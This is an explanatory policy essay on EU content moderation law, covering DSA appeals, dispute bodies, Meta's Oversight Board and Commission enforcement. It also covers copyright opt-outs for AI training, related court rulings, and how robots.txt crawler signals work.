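In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek, a law professor, argued that regulators should concentrate on decisions platforms make "upstream of any individual case". These include how sure software must be before it removes a post, how many reviewers to employ for each language, and what the feed recommends. Each of these choices determines what happens to millions of posts before anyone complains. Douek argued that most regulators and scholars mistakenly pictured moderation as something like a court, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another, and so thought that giving each user an appeal would make platforms accountable.

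The YouTube episode supports Douek's argument. Only about three removals in a hundred led to an appeal. If one in ten of the others was also a mistake, that would be 1.1 million videos, about seven times as many as YouTube restored on appeal. A stricter threshold for removal could have kept many of them up. Douek's remedies came from administrative law, which governs how public agencies work. For example, a platform would separate the staff who enforce its rules from those who handle growth or political relations, and would publish its moderation plans and report on them every year.

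One objection to regulating whole systems is that it can leave wrongly penalized users without a remedy. If a classifier wrongly disables a shopkeeper's account, a lower error rate next year doesn't help her. She needs her account back this week, but nobody has to review her case unless she has a right to a decision on it. Individual complaints also help regulators, who would otherwise have to rely on the platform's own reports of how often wrongful suspensions happen. And it is easier to prove that a platform failed to answer a complaint than that it assessed a risk badly.

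Appeals, however, favour people with the time, confidence and language skills to make them, and a platform can satisfy everyone who appeals while its software keeps making the same mistake with everyone else. Douek's point about priorities still holds despite the objection, but it is a weak reason for taking appeals away.

### Two kinds of duty in one law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 imposes both. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

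Suppose a knife maker in Lyon posts a photograph of a kitchen knife, and Instagram removes it as a forbidden weapon. Under Article 17 the platform must send him a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the platform did and on what facts, whether software found the post or made the decision, which law or rule the platform applied, and how he can challenge the result. Article 20 gives him at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide his complaint by software alone. Under Article 21 he can also go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform normally pays the body's fees even if it wins. The body's decision is not binding, but the platform must deal with it in good faith.

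The Act exempts some cases where the duty would achieve little. Platforms owe no statement to people who send deceptive advertising in bulk, and they owe one only to users whose electronic contact details they have. They nearly always have these details for account holders, so Bisnode's problem of paying for millions of letters hardly arises.

The systemic duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess every year the risks their systems create, including the spread of illegal goods, harm to children and damage to free expression. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Under Article 37, an independent firm must audit their compliance each year. The service chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. If the auditor finds fault, the service has a month to set out what it will change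 or to justify changing nothing. It must publish these reports, though it may remove confidential passages.

### Hundreds of millions of reasons

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, stripped of personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary, because earlier transparency reports gave only totals covering six months or more. The study analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design still leaves platforms wide discretion over what they disclose.

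*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analyzed all 156 million statements that eight large social networks submitted in the first two months. In most cases, software both found the material and made the decision. X, formerly Twitter, reported using no automation. TikTok made more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Differences that large may reflect how companies count as much as how strictly they moderate.

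*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) extended the analysis to 100 days and 353 million records, and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports. Much of the data was inconsistent, and X's was the worst. Platforms fill in the automation fields themselves, and the database does not include the posts, so outsiders can find contradictions between two reports but cannot judge whether a particular removal was right.

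The reasons platforms give contain little detail. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), each record has 35 fields, but the main field for subject matter is a choice from 17 categories, three of them residual. Two fields that would make the category more precise are optional. The paper cites earlier research that found most entries mention a violation of the platform's terms and little else. Article 17 requires a statement to be as precise and specific "as reasonably possible", but no guidance explains how precise that is, so each platform decides for itself.

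Automation has therefore made individual notices very easy to send but, in most cases, nearly uninformative. The knife maker may get a somewhat fuller message than the public copy in the database, but if the only reason given is that he broke the rules on restricted goods, he cannot tell whether the software mistook his knife for a weapon or objected to the price in the caption, so he has little to argue with. He still learns from the notice that the removal was deliberate and where he can complain, which is more than the six and a half million people in Bisnode's database learned.

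Platforms could write better notices without spending much more. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* uses language models to match the database's categories with particular clauses of platforms' rules, and a platform could do the same before it notifies the user. But a classifier often produces only a score, and a language model asked to explain that score afterwards may write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the removal. Users would find that harder to contest than a vague notice, because it would appear to explain the decision.

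### Winning by default

In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine certified dispute bodies in eight member states. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software. They therefore have an interest in the system's success, though the figures they report are unfavorable to it.

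The largest body for which detailed figures exist is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. In the year to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and took 65 days on average to decide, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of the 2,907 cases where it could review the content. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Including these default decisions, users won 88 per cent of the time, but most of their wins were only formal.

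| Complaint, April 2025 to March 2026 | Eligible disputes | Disputes in which the Centre reviewed the content | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left a reported post up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Appeals Centre Europe can open a link to a post that is still online, but it cannot view a suspended account and must rely on the platform for evidence. The process therefore works worst for users who have lost their accounts, for reasons that the platforms control. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes claimed they could not find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile.

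People mainly bring disputes they expect to win, as uploaders do with Content ID, so a reversal rate of 59 per cent doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. The Centre also sees very few of the decisions. At the rate of the first 100 days, the eight social networks would issue about 1.3 billion statements a year. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the Centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, or about one for every 30,000 statements. That was a large increase, and the Centre more than doubled its review team to cope, but an outside body that reviews decisions one at a time can correct only a tiny share of errors.

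Even a reasoned decision in the user's favour may change nothing. The dispute body User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings, including cases decided on missing information, and in 72.1 per cent of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and colleagues found that users ended up with what they had asked for 69 per cent of the time at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and below 7 per cent at Meta's platforms. The rate was about ten times higher at TikTok than at Meta under the same law and the same dispute body, which suggests that the obstacle is the company's willingness and not the number of cases.

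When a platform does co-operate, the remedy can be specific. A Czech photographer had blurred the nipples in a nude photograph, as Meta's rules require, and Facebook removed it anyway. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer complained.

### One appeal in 8,600

Meta also created its own review body, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. Its members are academics, journalists and former politicians who take appeals from users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust and added $30 million in 2024, enough to run it through 2027. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts but not its recommendations about rules, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

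The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, 31 of them in summary form, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Because the Board picks cases that raise wider questions instead of sampling at random, its decisions cannot be used to estimate how often Meta is wrong. Nearly all appeals get no ruling and serve mainly as a pool from which the Board chooses cases.

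The Board's recommendations can have a large effect even though it hears few cases. Meta had been removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", for people on its list of dangerous individuals, and the word led to more removals than any other. No number of individual appeals would have changed that rule. After Meta followed the Board's advice to allow the word in most contexts, the number of widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5 per cent. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and news from the Middle East during those months could also have changed what people wrote.

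The Board says that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74 per cent of its 317 recommendations. As of August 2025, published information confirmed only that Meta had carried out 60 in full and 47 in part, about a third of the total. For most of the rest, the Board has to rely on Meta's reports of progress.

Account suspensions, which the dispute bodies can rarely examine, have also reached Meta's Oversight Board. In June, Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the Board had "due process concerns" about them. In December the Board took up another case, described in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026), about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. Meta may well have been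 right to disable the account, but the Board can use the case to ask how Meta makes such decisions in general.

### Meta changes the rules, January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful conduct, and rely on user reports instead of automated searches to find less serious violations. It would keep automated searches for serious ones such as terrorism, child abuse, drugs and fraud. Meta said it had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes.

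This is the strongest evidence for Douek's view. If Meta removed three million items a day and one in ten was wrong, it made 300,000 mistakes a day. That is more than 200 a minute, which exceeds the number of cases the Board decided in all of 2024. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half within months, but that bullying and violent content on Facebook had risen slightly. The change therefore shifted some of the harm from people whose posts were wrongly removed to people who saw posts that Meta would previously have removed.

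It also shows the weakness of leaving systems to the companies. A few executives changed how Meta treated billions of posts without first asking the Board, which complained in April that Meta had acted hastily and had published no assessment of the effect on human rights. Users cannot vote those executives out, and in most of the world no regulator could demand the assessment. In Europe, Article 34 requires a platform to assess the risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

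### What the Commission has enforced

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It first found that a platform had broken the Act on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, two years after opening the investigation. According to BEUC's *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025), the case concerned deceptive design, opaque advertising and barriers to researchers' access to data. The deceptive design was the blue checkmark, which the Commission considered a misleading sign that an account was certified (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

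Later cases have tested the risk assessments themselves. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about online shopping and neglected how Temu's own recommendations might spread illegal products. Its preliminary findings against Meta also called the company's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) concludes that platforms can no longer judge their own compliance. The campaign group wants tougher enforcement and has reason to stress the successes, but these cases do show a regulator rejecting an assessment for its content, not just for being missing.

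The Commission has also challenged platform design. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* (2026) describes preliminary findings against both companies over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. No individual appeal could have raised this issue, because users appeal decisions about their posts, and a feed can keep a teenager awake without any such decision.

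The Digital Services Act's systemic duties can work slowly. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reported in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements had been seen billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

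On 30 November 2026, the Commission turned to the individual duties and made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists them. Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will drop prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first. People who appeal against a removal will get a text box to explain their objection and may attach up to three files. In October 2025, more than two years after the Act began to apply to Meta, the Commission had preliminarily found that users who appealed could neither explain why they disagreed nor send evidence.

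It is unclear whether a person will read the argument. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that Meta seems to use automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new attachments and how software will be involved, and to set deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Meta has four months to make the changes. The Commission told the German news site netzpolitik.org that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta's reporting system fully compliant. It has no other proceedings open on moderation or complaints at Meta.

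## Copyright opt-outs in Europe, 2019 to 2026

European users can contest the removal of a post afterwards, but a photographer who does not want her pictures in a training dataset has to refuse in advance, in a form that software can read. The EU adopted this opt-out rule in its 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

### Two exceptions

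Copyright normally lets the owner decide who may copy a work. Training a model involves copying because a developer usually has to put the works into a dataset, format them and process them (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Unless an exception applies, the developer needs a licence for each protected work. American developers rely on fair use, which courts judge case by case. The European directive instead has two exceptions for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis of digital text and data to find things like patterns and trends.

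Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner". For works on the open web, this means a machine-readable statement. Lawyers call this a rights reservation, and most other people call it an opt-out.

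Under Article 4, an owner who does nothing gives up the right to be asked. The directive's preamble lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable ways to object, although people write those terms for other people to read. Courts have disagreed since then about what "machine-readable" means.

### Who does the work

If a developer had to ask permission for each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pictures, and each request took ten minutes, the work would take 487,500 person-years. In practice, a developer could license millions of images at once from picture agencies, but this might leave out everyone not represented by an agency.

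Under Article 4 the photographer can put one instruction on her website for all crawlers to leave her 2,000 pictures alone, which might take her an hour. This large reduction in total work is the best argument for the opt-out, and it is a good one for people who publish only on their own sites.

Most photographers don't control every site where their pictures appear. If a photographer has 2,000 pictures on her own site, and each also appears on an agency's site, a customer's site, a social network and a blog that took it without asking, she controls the crawler settings for only 2,000 of the 10,000 copies. The agency and the social network decide what to tell crawlers about theirs, and the customer may want crawlers to visit. She has to find the blog before she can complain about it, and then look for other sites that have taken her pictures.

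She could argue that her refusal covers the picture wherever it appears, because Article 4 refers to reserving the use of works and does not mention web pages. But a crawler that reaches the blog finds no opt-out there. She could also argue that the blog's copy was never lawfully accessible. That may be correct, but the crawler cannot detect that someone other than the blogger took the picture.

### Refusing for a website or for a work

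An opt-out attached to a web address, such as one in robots.txt, is easy to make and obey, but it does not cover copies of the work at other addresses. An opt-out attached to the work itself can also cover those copies, but only if the AI developer recognises the work.

| Where the refusal is | Who can put it there | What it does for a copy on someone else's site |
|---|---|---|
| The website's robots.txt or terms | Whoever runs the site | Nothing |
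| Hidden data inside the image file | Whoever makes or edits the file | Works until someone strips the data, as many sites do on upload |
| A registry of web addresses | Anyone who finds the copy | Works for each address on the list |
| A registry of fingerprints | The owner | Works if the developer computes fingerprints and compares them |

The best-known registry came from Spawning, a company that artists helped to found. Its website, Have I Been Trained?, let people search the LAION-5B dataset for their pictures and mark the ones they wanted to withdraw. Stability AI said in December 2022 that it would honour these requests when it trained version 3 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Within a few months, Spawning reported about 80 million withdrawn images, roughly 1.4 per cent of the dataset.

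Spawning's list let the photographer include copies on sites she did not run, which a website's own settings could not do. But the list contained links to particular copies, so she had to find each one, and she could find only those in a published dataset. At first Spawning did not check that the person withdrawing a picture owned it. Other developers did not have to consult the list.

Newer systems try to identify the work itself. TDM·AI, for example, attaches the opt-out to a fingerprint computed from the file's content, similar to the fingerprints Content ID uses to recognise songs on YouTube. A developer that already computes fingerprints to remove duplicates could check them against a list of opted-out works with little extra work. However, a cropped or heavily edited copy may not match, and a registry that anyone can write to would attract false claims of ownership, as Content ID has.

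Opting out, by any method, does not change a model that has already been trained. Copying that Article 4 permitted in 2023 remains lawful even if the photographer objects in 2026. The developer may not keep its copies after it finishes mining, but the directive does not require it to retrain, and the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion kept whatever they had learned from the pictures that artists withdrew. A new opt-out takes effect at the next crawl, and only against developers that have not already collected the picture.

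### Robert Kneschke's photograph

Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg over a picture that LAION had downloaded from a photo platform in 2021 to check whether the caption matched. The platform's terms prohibited automated programs from scraping the site.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, which allows no opt-out. It did not need to decide the Article 4 question but suggested that LAION would have lost under that article. The court reasoned that language models can understand ordinary sentences, so a ban written in plain language might well count as machine-readable. Rightholders emphasized this suggestion, which would have made millions of existing terms and conditions valid opt-outs.

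On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and disagreed with the lower court about his opt-out. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the terms banned indexing, scraping and caching by bots but never mentioned text or data mining. For the opt-out to count, software had to be able to work out that the ban extended to mining, and the court found that no software could do so in 2021. LAION could therefore rely on Article 4 as well as the research exception.

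Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), by Paul Keller, explains that the court required a machine to be able to capture and interpret the words of an opt-out, so that an automated process excludes the work. Because the court judged this by the technology of 2021, Keller doubts that it would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. The same sentence on a website may have had no legal effect when LAION copied the picture but be a valid opt-out now.

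LAION had argued that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without any risk of error. This is a stricter standard than LAION applied to its own data, since it used CLIP to determine which of 50 billion captions matched their images. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle either. If each site's terms ran to 4,000 tokens, a crawler's operator could have a language model read the terms of a million sites for about 400 dollars, assuming a price of ten cents per million tokens. Some readings would be wrong, but the developer could skip sites whose terms were in doubt.

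Courts elsewhere disagree about the form an opt-out must take. Keller describes a 2024 Dutch ruling that required an opt-out to be one automated systems can detect and process in practice, and an October 2025 Danish ruling that accepted a ban in a publicly accessible privacy or data policy. Neither case involved AI training. Kneschke's case is now pending at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

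Even a perfect opt-out would not have helped the photographer against LAION. The appeal court held that LAION was doing research, although companies could use the results. But a company that downloads the picture from LAION's link makes its own copy, and Article 4 applies to that copy. The company must check for an opt-out at the linked address, because LAION's list does not include opt-outs.

### Nine songs inside a model

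A month before the Hamburg appeal ruling, the Munich Regional Court ruled that Article 4 does not cover one kind of copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI's models produced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts.

The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that a model that can reproduce a memorised work contains a copy of it, even though the copy consists of numerical weights. The mining exception covers the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse its training data. In the court's view, it does not cover a copy that stays in the finished model, because that copy goes beyond extracting information and damages the owner's ability to sell the work. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers, because the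 users' prompts had been simple. The ruling of 11 November 2025 was open to appeal, and OpenAI disputed it.

On this reasoning an owner does not have to opt out, because the exception never applied. The owner also doesn't need the developer's records. GEMA could prove its case by typing questions into a chatbot, one of the few ways an outsider can check what went into a model. This method succeeds mainly with famous works, which appear many times in the training data. A photographer whose picture appeared once would probably get nothing recognisable back, and so could not tell from the output whether the developer had used it.

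### What the AI Act adds

If a developer ignores an opt-out made under the directive, the copyright owner has to discover this and sue. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act gives a regulator part of the job of enforcement. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly for identifying and respecting opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The duty covers free and open-source models too. According to the Act's preamble, it applies to any provider that offers its model in the EU, wherever the model was trained.

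This is a systemic duty. The European Commission's AI Office can ask whether a provider has a policy and follows it, and can fine the provider. As with the training summaries, it does not look into particular works, and it cannot award the photographer damages.

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that providers can sign to show how they comply. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to keep an up-to-date copyright policy, to crawl only what is lawfully accessible, and to stay off websites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. Their crawlers must obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols. Signatories must also try to prevent infringing output and name a contact for copyright owners' complaints.

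The complaints procedure restores a small individual duty. Signatories undertake to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, though they may reject those that are plainly unfounded or excessive. The photographer can complain to a developer, but she still needs some reason to think that it ignored her refusal, and the Code does not oblige it to tell her whether it used her picture. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds both companies, but they have to show compliance with its copyright rules in some other way.

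The Code mentions other protocols without naming them. There are many, including one from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, and one from a group of mostly American publishers. Keller reports that by December 2025 the Commission was consulting on which protocols providers must obey. He has a stake in the outcome because he edits a draft vocabulary for such signals at an internet standards body. He points out that courts can only rule on past cases and technology, and cannot supply terms with the same meaning for every crawler.

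### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Europe's highest court has not yet ruled on any of this. Its first case about generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*, which a court near Budapest referred in April 2025 and which was heard in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Like Company runs Hungarian news portals that are open to anyone and funded by advertising. It relies on a separate right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over the online use of their publications.

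*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the one example the company produced. The company's site had reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise the article, Google's chatbot Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, and critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt, none of which was in the article.

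On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the Court his independent opinion. Judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. Szpunar proposed that the Court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discussed training for completeness and concluded that Article 4 generally permits it. He warns in the introduction that he sometimes gives "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions. His remarks on training are therefore weaker guidance than the rest of the opinion, though they are the most senior guidance European developers have had.

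Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, summarises the limits he would set. Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get round technical barriers. They must respect opt-outs, which owners can express through robots.txt or Google-Extended, Google's setting for refusing AI use. Website terms might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them. This is close to the Hamburg test, but applied to today's technology instead of 2021's.

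Szpunar points to the training summaries that the AI Act requires as a way for owners to find out whether a developer obeyed an opt-out. Those summaries would rarely tell an owner anything about her own work. Like Company had this difficulty in its own case, where its questions about training failed partly for lack of proof that Google had used its articles.

*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an academic analysis of the same case, argues that the mining exception does not fit generative AI. Its main reason is the "three-step test", an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. A model whose output replaces the works it learned from would seem to fail the test. Szpunar considered the test and decided that it did not change his reading. The disagreement depends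 largely on whether AI output replaces the originals, which probably differs between a news report, a stock photograph and a novel.

### What a chatbot may repeat

Szpunar focused mostly on Gemini's answers. When a user asks a question, Gemini can fetch current web pages and compose its reply from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He considers this an online use of the article, but says it infringes only in some circumstances, because the publisher's right protects the way an article tells the news, not the news itself.

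The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026) gives two such circumstances. The chatbot may have accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has no credible and effective measures against them.

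Szpunar rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to all has implicitly agreed to this. He thought the test was probably not met for the dolphins. The swimming pool in the answer was made up, so its description was clearly not copied.

Under his rule, a site like Like Company's can lose visits and advertising money without any infringement, because a chatbot may give readers all the facts in an article in different words. The principle behind this is sensible, since nobody should own a piece of news. But an opt-out from training does not prevent this loss, and the publisher's only defence is to keep the chatbot's crawler out.

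### Can publishers say no?

Szpunar thought his approach left publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this. He and a second reader searched the opinion's 239 points for claims about the market, such as how licences, prices or traffic work. They found 34, of which 18 cited no source. Schrepel accepts that several of these are standard and that a missing source does not make a claim wrong.

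Schrepel's main objection is that publishers have worse alternatives than Google if talks fail. According to Szpunar, Google uses the same bots to index pages for search and to collect them for its chatbot, and blocking them may affect how a publisher's site appears in search results. A publisher that refuses Google therefore risks losing search readers, while Google can take the same news from another site. Szpunar used this fact to show that leaving a site open is not consent, and Schrepel answers that it also shows why blocking Google isn't a practical option for publishers.

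The argument is weaker for training, because Google-Extended lets a site refuse training without blocking the search crawler. It is strongest for small sites that depend on search. A large newspaper with paying subscribers and exclusive reporting can hold out longer, and some have sold licences.

Schrepel also notes that five competition authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020 and that the opinion cites none of them. The European Commission had opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months earlier. Publishers have complained to EU and national antitrust regulators, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

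Sixteen days later Szpunar gave an opinion on a Belgian law meant to help publishers bargain with online services. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that a country may have an authority supervise the negotiations and may make the services hand over the information needed to work out a price, provided both sides stay free to walk away without a contract. Such rules would help a publisher that does not know what its articles are worth to a platform, but would do little for one that cannot afford to walk away. The Court has not ruled in either case.

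### Proposals to change the European rule

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that went well beyond opt-outs. Parliament wanted developers to list the protected works they use and pay for them, and it rejected a flat-rate licence that would let them train on everything. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation. The think tank CEPA reports that the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has insisted that the mining exception covers AI training.

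The Commission held a consultation on copyright in the autumn. Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind the free licences of that name, complains in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a standard and an EU registry. It also wants a levy to go into a general fund for open information, without giving individual authors a right to payment.

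A public registry would solve some of the problems that Spawning could not. Developers could not claim not to know about an official list. Each entry would carry a date, so the AI Office could sample a developer's dataset and count the works copied after their owners had opted out. To cover copies on other people's sites, the registry would have to list works as well as web addresses, and somebody would have to check who owned each work. Owners who had never heard of the registry would still count as having agreed.

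Industry groups defend the opt-out but want to limit what it demands of them. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council, calls the European system balanced. Under it, developers would not need a licence for every item, and the law would not presume they had used a work unless they proved otherwise. Biga also argues that copyright still protects creators against infringing output, so the training stage may not be the best place to protect them. The Munich case supports this argument for song lyrics, but a photographer may have no infringing output to complain about if a model has absorbed their style or subject without copying any one picture.

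Biga writes that no rule can give both sides everything, and that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He also accepts that opt-outs work only if they are standardised and machine-readable. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, wants international standards too, and warns the Commission against imposing opt-out mechanisms that he considers ineffective. He writes for a project of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. International standards would spare developers from following different rules in each market, but waiting for them harms owners, since developers go on crawling in the meantime.

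### Britain drops its opt-out

Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the directive, and its own mining exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, an exception like Article 4 with an opt-out and some transparency duties. Musicians, writers and newspapers campaigned against it.

More than 11,000 people and organisations responded. Of those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent backed the government's plan. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, and creative workers had organised to take part, but the government could hardly claim that the copyright owners it meant to protect wanted its plan. In March 2026 it reported to Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option.

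British owners have therefore kept the right to be asked before a company trains on their work in Britain, but companies can train elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal.

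## Crawler signals, from robots.txt to the shared opt-out of October 2026

An owner who objects to AI training still has to communicate that objection to crawlers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, studied websites in five European countries and found that more than 93 per cent of opt-outs in each country were lines in robots.txt, a file that dates from the early years of the web.

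### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994, when a badly written crawler could overwhelm a web server by requesting pages too quickly. The owner of a site puts a plain text file at a fixed address, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before fetching anything else. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
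Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Each group starts with the name of a crawler, and the asterisk stands for any crawler that has no group of its own. Google's search crawler could therefore fetch everything except the drafts. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, would stay out of the whole site. Common Crawl's CCBot could fetch only the press pages, because the rule with the longest matching path applies. A crawler that has its own group ignores the general one, which some site owners don't expect. If this file barred GPTBot only from a folder of photographs, GPTBot could fetch the drafts.

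For 28 years this was only a convention. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as a formal standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022. Koster wrote it with three Google employees. Crawlers may use a saved copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to have effect. RFC 9309 also warns that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". If a crawler ignores the file, the server will normally still send the page.

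### A rule for every crawler

Writing a robots.txt file takes a few minutes, but keeping it up to date is much harder. A photographer who wants to refuse every AI company has to know the name of each company's crawler, and the file will have no rule against a company that starts crawling tomorrow. Names also change. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2024 that many sites were blocking two names that Anthropic no longer used, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler the company was running. Lawenda found that, among sites that block AI crawlers by name, the share listing only one company's crawlers ranged from 20 per cent in Poland to 42 per cent in Slovakia.

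She could instead close the site to all crawlers except the search engines she names. This covers new AI crawlers, but it also shuts out new search engines, web archives and researchers.

Another difficulty is that robots.txt was designed to control fetching, but a company can fetch a page once and use it for several purposes. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on 22 October that Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote RFC 9309, made this point in a video. Google had already worked around the problem with Google-Extended, a name that belongs to no crawler. If a site disallows that name in robots.txt, Google does not use the site's pages to train its Gemini models or for "grounding" in the Gemini app, which means fetching pages to support an answer, but the site stays in Google's search results. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the setting does not cover AI Overviews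 or AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search.

### Which sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these refusals. It audited 14,000 domains that had supplied text to three well-known training collections, and tracked changes in their robots.txt files and terms of service. One of the collections was C4, which Google built from a 2019 Common Crawl archive. By 2024 robots.txt files had closed about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these closures had happened within a year.

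The terms of service were much stricter than robots.txt, and restricted crawling for about 45 per cent of C4. Many sites therefore prohibited crawling in their terms but allowed it in robots.txt, perhaps because lawyers write the terms and technical staff write robots.txt. A crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss the restrictions in the terms.

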